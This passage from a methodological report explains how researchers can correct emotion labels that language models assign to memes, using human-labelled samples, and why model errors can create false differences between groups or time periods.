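To estimate the overall share, the researcher multiplies each group's percentage by the group's share of all 10,400 memes and adds the results. This narrows the interval from ± 3.2 to about ± 2.9 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues recommend the same approach for ratings, where the researcher uses the human sample to find the average human rating for each model rating, assigns each meme the average that matches its model rating, and averages these values over the collection. In their simulations, this approach gave the narrowest intervals when human and model ratings were not linearly related.

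### Choosing which items people label

The sample that people label can favor some items over others, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the researcher weights the labels accordingly, as in the earlier disgust example. Dobi and colleagues select content with a probability proportional to the product of its view count and a risk score from another model.

For estimating an overall share, the ideal number of human labels in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the human answers in it. Groups where the model's output leaves more doubt therefore get more labels relative to their size. In the three-group example, this means labelling about 150 borderline memes instead of 80, about 70 that the model labels angry instead of 48, and about 180 of the rest instead of 272. The total is still 400 human labels, but the interval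 narrows from ± 2.9 to ± 2.6 points.

In practice, nobody knows these standard deviations at the start. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, propose learning them along the way. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect human labels at random until there are enough to start learning, for example 30.
2. Use these labels to predict the human answer for each new item from the model's output, and how uncertain that prediction is.
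3. Send the item to people with a probability proportional to the uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. Weight the human labels by the inverse of these probabilities, update the predictions and calculate a new interval.

The intervals remain valid even if the researcher checks them after every label and stops once they are narrow enough. Ordinary intervals do not, because each check adds another chance of missing the true value. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

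Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 385 randomly chosen human labels, even without a model, so it is the better choice when the researcher can fix the sample size in advance. The adaptive method makes more sense when new posts keep arriving and the researcher wants to monitor the share continuously.

### What correction cannot repair

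All these methods assume that the human-labelled sample is representative of the rest of the collection. If people label the 400 most popular memes and these are unusually sarcastic, the model will miss more anger in the sample than elsewhere, and the 8-point correction will be too large. Dropping memes without a clear majority, or choosing the prompt on the same 400 memes, causes a similar problem.

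The sample also has to use the same unit as the claim, which for Pinterest is views. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate their model's error rates on samples drawn the same way as their main data. A convenient test set could give the wrong rates if widely seen content is harder to label.

Using error rates from another collection is risky, even if the model and prompt are identical. In the earlier example, a quarter of the sampled memes were ironic, and the model found 25% of the ironic anger and 90% of the sincere anger. Suppose that sample is used to correct the count for a collection where half of the memes are ironic, but the ironic and sincere memes are otherwise like those in the sample. The true share of anger there is 35%, and the model labels 12.5% of the memes as angry. The Rogan-Gladen correction raises the estimate to only 25%, and prediction-powered inference raises it to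 24%.

Correcting with borrowed error rates can also make the estimate worse. If the true share is 5% and the false positive rate is 5% instead of the borrowed 2.5%, the meme model's raw estimate will be 7.3%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction will raise it to 10%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias from mismatched error rates is proportional to 1/(r − f), so it is largest for weak models. The mismatch can be large. When Mistral Large judged answers to the same set of biology questions, r − f was 0.38 for answers from one AI model and 0.09 for answers from another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) raises the same concern about prediction-powered inference. It rejects a separate set of 288 checked items as a correction sample because nothing showed that the errors in that set would match those in the main data.

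Biased human labels also bias the corrected estimate. Bessghaier and colleagues repeated their calculation using each of their two original annotators as the reference. The model had labelled 23.3% of posts educational. The corrected share was 12.7% with one annotator's labels, 24.0% with the other's, and 19.5% with the final labels, after a third person had settled disagreements. The published interval of 16.8% to 22.4% contains neither annotator's figure because it reflects uncertainty about which posts were sampled, not about who labelled them. Reporting a separate estimate for each rater is an easy way to show how much the result depends on the rater.

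An unclear definition causes a bias that neither a better model nor more human labels will remove. Halterman and Keith compare four established definitions of a protest. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another has no minimum size and includes violence. In simulations with 10,000 model labels and 1,000 human labels, they left violence out of the definition given to both the model and the human labelers, although it mattered to the research question. The corrected estimates were always biased, and a more accurate model only narrowed the interval around the wrong answer. The simulations estimated an effect in a regression, but the same problem applies to estimating how common an emotion is.

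Emotion words leave at least as much room for interpretation. If the instructions don't specify whether mild irritation counts as anger, raters might call 15% of memes angry or 30%, and the corrected estimate will reflect whichever reading they chose. Halterman and Keith suggest that a definition is complete enough when two experts who use only the written instructions agree almost perfectly. Emotion raters seldom agree that closely, partly because their reactions differ, so for evoked emotion it makes more sense to estimate the share of viewers' reactions that are anger. The same formulas apply, with the proportion of raters who answered "anger" for each meme in place of a yes-or-no label.

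## Comparing groups and testing hypotheses

Many studies compare emotions between groups instead of estimating a single share. A researcher may ask whether one community posts more angry memes than another, or whether anger has increased since an election. As in the earlier example of men and women, if the model makes different errors in the two groups, the results can show a difference that human raters would not find.

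### A false difference between two communities

Suppose that 30% of the memes in each of two communities are angry. Community A is more sarcastic, so the model finds only half of its angry memes, compared with 80% of those in community B. In both communities, it wrongly labels 2.5% of the other memes as angry. It therefore reports

A: 0.50 × 30% + 0.025 × 70% = 16.75%

B: 0.80 × 30% + 0.025 × 70% = 25.75%.

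With 5,000 memes from each community, the usual 95% interval for the difference is 9.0 ± 1.6 percentage points. The result looks highly significant.

The model's overall accuracy is a respectable 88%, the average of 83% for memes in A and 92% for those in B, so a single accuracy figure does not reveal the problem. Correcting both communities with the same error rates does not remove the false gap either. With the pooled sensitivity of 65%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 22.8% for A and 37.2% for B, which widens the gap to 14.4 points. Prediction-powered inference with one pooled correction adds 8.75 points to both shares, so the gap stays at 9 points.

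*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* gives the general rule. In each group, the model's net error is

b = f(1 − θ) − (1 − r)θ,

which is the share of memes it wrongly includes minus the share it misses. The error in the reported difference is the net error in one group minus the net error in the other. Here the net errors are −13.25 points in A and −4.25 in B, which accounts for the whole gap.

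Equal error rates also distort comparisons, though less dangerously. If the model finds 50% of angry memes (r) and wrongly labels 2.5% of the others as angry (f) in both groups, it will report true shares of 10% and 40% as 7.25% and 21.5%. Every difference is multiplied by r − f, here 0.475. Equal error rates cannot create or reverse a difference as long as r is larger than f.

In a real example, the same study, from October 2026, compared how often language models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up prompts. On 288 responses, the automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) after one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) after another. These counts are small, and a test across all six prompts could not rule out chance.

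A comparison on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt expressing certainty than after a neutral one. The reference rater found only 2.3 points more, with an interval that included zero. Because the reference rater was a language model, this shows that two automatic raters can disagree about a comparison, but it doesn't show which is right.

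### A human sample for each group

The remedy is to correct each group's estimate with its own random sample of human labels. With 400 human labels per community, ordinary prediction-powered inference would on average estimate no difference between A and B, with an interval of about ±4.9 points. Using the human labels alone would give an interval of ±6.4 points.

One random sample of 800 memes from the combined collection would work about as well if the communities were the same size. But if one community supplied only 5% of the memes, it would get about 40 human labels, so it is safer to fix the number of memes sampled from each community.

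Small samples make separate corrections very imprecise. *Validating the Comparison* checked 48 responses per prompt and estimated one corrected difference at 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 20% from one of 30% would take about 292 cases outside the category in each group.

The raters should see memes from both groups in shuffled order, and they need to understand both communities. If they miss the sarcasm in group A's memes as often as the model does, the correction will preserve the false difference.

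### Trends and changes of model

The groups being compared can also be time periods. Suppose a community's true share of anger stays at 30% for two years, while the proportion of that anger expressed ironically rises from 20% to 60%. If the model detects 90% of sincere anger and 25% of ironic anger, as in an earlier example, its overall sensitivity falls from 77% to 51%. The reported share of anger then falls from 25% to 17%, even though the true share is the same and only the way people express it has changed.

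A human-rated sample from the first year would not reveal this. Each period needs its own sample, or at least the first and last periods do, along with any point where the community's style or membership may have changed. Ideally, the same people rate all periods together in random order, because raters' standards can drift too. They may need some background on older memes whose jokes have dated.

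Changing the model midway can produce a sudden jump in the results. If the old version finds 50% of angry memes and the new one finds 80%, a constant 30% share of angry memes appears to rise from 16.75% to 25.75% on the day of the change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that commercial models may change without notice. A monthly repeat run, as described earlier, would reveal such a change.

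If researchers can't relabel everything with one model version, they can treat the data from before and after the version change as separate periods and have human raters label a sample from each. Running both versions on the same memes shows how much their labels differ, but not which version is closer to human raters.

The choice of model can also change the size of an estimated effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on argumentative writing in science, using eight open models to score the texts. The estimated treatment effect ranged from 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B.

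### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

The largest test of this problem used text. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another, once with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

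A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, or if they missed or reversed one that the human labels showed. Labels from the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest for about half.

The 31% is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out as significant. Among those with a real difference, the labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

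The 31% somewhat overstates how badly the models did, because a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels counts as a wrong conclusion. When Baumann and colleagues tested directly whether the estimates from human and model labels differed, they found a significant difference in only about 60% of the wrong conclusions. Some of the others could be small shifts across the significance threshold. Error rates approached 70% for results near p = 0.05, so a borderline result from model labels is very weak evidence.

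Nakamura and colleagues raise a more basic objection to studies of this kind, arguing that a mismatch with a human label should not automatically count as the model's error, since the text or the instructions may be ambiguous. In their tests, recent models agreed with attentive people about as often as those people agreed with one another, and clearer instructions increased both kinds of agreement.

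The objection is weaker here because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the raters disagreed. Good overall agreement is also weak evidence that comparisons between groups are accurate. Nakamura and colleagues used 100 texts per task, far too few to rule out a 9-point difference in net error between two groups.

### Why choosing a prompt matters so much and so little

Prompt style hardly affected the average risk, while the task mattered much more. Whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, and that model explained only 15% of the total variation.

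Yet by choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could have found a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. They could also have hidden 98% of the real differences and reversed 68% of them. When the choice was limited to the seven best models, these figures fell to 70%, 68% and 20%.

These findings are compatible because no prompt style was reliably safer than another, but each prompt changed the results of different hypotheses. With 18 models and at least five prompts per task, there were roughly 90 versions to choose from, and one convenient result was enough to produce a false positive. Requiring two of the best models to produce the same false positive lowered the 70% only to 61%. Agreement between two models therefore offers little protection if researchers chose them after seeing the results.

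Agreement among human raters did not predict which tasks were risky, but a relationship would have been hard to find because agreement varied so little. After disputed texts were removed, all but five of the tasks with a known Krippendorff's alpha had a value of 1.

Humour detection was among the safest tasks, with a risk of 2% for GPT-4o, but it used posts from a Reddit forum for jokes and only 22 hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about irony in memes. The task closest to this report's subject was labelling the emotion in Reddit comments from GoEmotions, where GPT-4o's risk was 31%. At least three raters had all chosen the same emotion for each of those comments, so ordinary comments would probably be harder.

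All the tasks were text, the models are now outdated, and there seems to be no comparable study of images. The problem persists with newer models on text. In the offensiveness test by Mehrotra and colleagues, GPT-5.2's uncorrected 90% intervals contained an age group's true average only 12% of the time, compared with 95% after correction with human labels.

### Correcting a regression

A comparison often needs to account for several things at once, such as a meme's community, its date and the length of its caption. Researchers normally use a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with each of these while holding the others constant. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a way to correct such an analysis, called design-based supervised learning:

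1. Select items for human labelling at random, with a known probability π for each item.
2. Split the collection into, say, five parts. For each part, use the human labels from the other four to train a program that predicts the human label from the model's label and any other useful information.
3. Calculate a corrected outcome for every item.
4. Run the regression on the corrected outcomes.

The corrected outcome is

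ỹ = g + (R / π)(y − g),

where g is the program's prediction, y is the human label, and R is 1 if people labelled the item and 0 if they did not. Suppose that g is 0.2 for each of ten angry memes, and that people label one meme in ten. Nine of the memes keep the value 0.2, and the one that people labelled gets 0.2 + (1 − 0.2)/0.1 = 8.2. No meme can be 820% angry, but the ten values average exactly 1, which is right for ten angry memes.

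In large samples, the estimates are unbiased and the intervals are valid however biased the model is, provided that every item has a known, nonzero chance of human labelling and the human labels are correct. The earlier corrections have the same requirements. Without explanatory variables, the method estimates a share and works much like prediction-powered inference. If community is an explanatory variable, the human labels from each community correct that community's average, so the false difference between A and B disappears apart from sampling error.

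Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 text datasets. In one test, a regression on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, the typical error was 14% lower than with human labels alone. With better model labels, it was 31% lower.

For the other 17 datasets, they estimated how common each category was, using 100 human labels. These were the results for a task with six emotions, on which the model was right about 70% of the time:

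| Method | 95% intervals that contain the true share | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 67.2% | 2.9 |
| Human labels alone | 94.2% | 3.7 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 94.0% | 3.2 |

The correction fixed the intervals but slightly increased the typical error, because it replaced a moderate bias with random variation from only 100 human labels. On a task about toxic language, where the model was much less accurate, the correction lowered the typical error from 34.9 points to 4.9. Human labels alone did almost as well, with a typical error of 5.0 points.

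### How a valid correction can miss real effects

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method. Uncorrected model labels led to false positives for 30–38% of hypotheses with no real difference, even when the researchers replaced some of the labels with human ones. The related method lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it substantially. But the corrections increased the share of real differences that the analyses missed by up to 60 percentage points.

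This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers bias and the validity of intervals but not the ability to detect small effects. Suppose 30% of memes in community A and 39% in community B are angry, and the model makes the same errors as before. With 50 human labels per community, ordinary prediction-powered inference gives an interval of about ±14 points around the estimated difference, so the researcher would detect the real 9-point difference only about a quarter of the time. With 400 labels per community, the chance rises to about 94%.

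The study's comparison was also demanding because the reference conclusions came from human labels for whole datasets, some with nearly 10,000 texts. Even perfect labels for 100 texts would miss many differences that labels for 10,000 can detect. Analyses of uncorrected model labels miss fewer differences because they treat every model label as a human one, which is also why they produce so many false positives.

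Baumann and colleagues found that using 1,000 human labels alone worked best on average, and led to wrong conclusions for about 20% of hypotheses. More surprisingly, corrected model labels did worse than the human labels used to correct them. Rare categories are probably part of the reason, since some tasks had more than 40 categories and the correction sometimes failed because there were too few labelled examples. Having humans label uncertain texts instead of random ones made little difference.

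### What label probabilities add

As the earlier example of borderline memes showed, keeping the model's probabilities can narrow a corrected interval. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026), Wang and Li compared two versions of the same answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. One version kept the probability the model gave each category, and the other kept only the most probable category. They used both in regressions on three text datasets, about hate speech, protest events and opinion in news sentences.

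The probabilities lowered the error in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset without human correction, but in all nine with it. They lowered the error by 3–21% with a correction like prediction-powered inference, and by 0.6–4% with design-based supervised learning. The gain is smaller with design-based supervised learning because it already learns from the human labels how to adjust the model's answers.

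Keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6–12% for news sentences, 7–11% for protest events, and 0–6% for hate speech. Asking for probabilities takes little effort, so the gain is worth having, but it cannot replace a larger human sample.

Wang and Li also give some reason to be more optimistic about newer models. In their tests, design-based supervised learning with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine combinations, unlike the average result in the older study. However, they measured the error in the estimates, not the share of wrong conclusions.

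Correcting the estimates reduces bias but can add random variation. On protest events, the uncorrected estimates from all three models were closer to the truth than the corrected ones. A researcher could not have known this without human labels for the whole dataset, because uncorrected estimates have no valid confidence intervals.

### Correcting without human labels

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a method that needs no human labels. It combines three or more sets of imperfect labels, for example from different models, estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and then corrects the regression. The method makes a strong assumption that the models' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and for measured features of the item, such as its language or difficulty.

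Sarcasm could easily break this assumption. If three models all label mock praise as sincere, they agree with one another, and the method can treat their shared error as the correct label. The assumption could still hold if the measured features identify the sarcastic items, but models have trouble identifying those items. Egami and Shin offer tests that can reveal some shared errors, and they describe the method as a complement to human labels. For memes, the method is better used as an extra check than as the main analysis.

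### A procedure for comparisons

A researcher comparing emotions between groups or periods can proceed as follows:

1. Before labelling, write down the comparison, the smallest difference that would matter, and the main configuration (model, prompt and settings). Add a few reasonable alternatives, such as a second model and two paraphrased prompts.
2. Draw a random human sample from each group or period, large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters.
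3. Correct each group with its own human labels, and report the corrected difference with its interval. For a regression, use design-based supervised learning.
4. Repeat the analysis under every alternative on the list and report all the results, including the inconvenient ones.
5. Calculate how large an error would reverse the conclusion.

The repeated analyses are easier to interpret after correction. Raw shares from different prompts can differ widely because each prompt has its own bias, but the corrected shares all estimate the same human figure and should differ only by sampling error. If they differ by more, the likely causes are a mistake in the sampling or too few human labels for the correction to work.

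The last step uses the same formula as the example at the start. Suppose that the model reports 10% anger in community C and 25.75% in community B. The human samples put its sensitivity at 50% in C and 80% in B, with a false positive rate of 2.5% in both, so the corrected shares are 15.8% and 30%. For C to be as angry as B, the model would have to find only 27.5% of C's angry memes:

0.275 × 30% + 0.025 × 70% = 10%.

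The researcher can compare this figure with the human sample. With 400 labelled memes from C, about 63 of them angry, the interval for sensitivity is roughly 38% to 62%, so an error large enough to remove the difference is unlikely. With only 100, the interval is about 25% to 75%, and the difference might not be real. An error in the false positive rate could not explain the difference, because even a rate of zero would raise C's share only to 20%. This check is rough because it treats B's error rates as known. The interval for the corrected difference accounts for the uncertainty in both groups.
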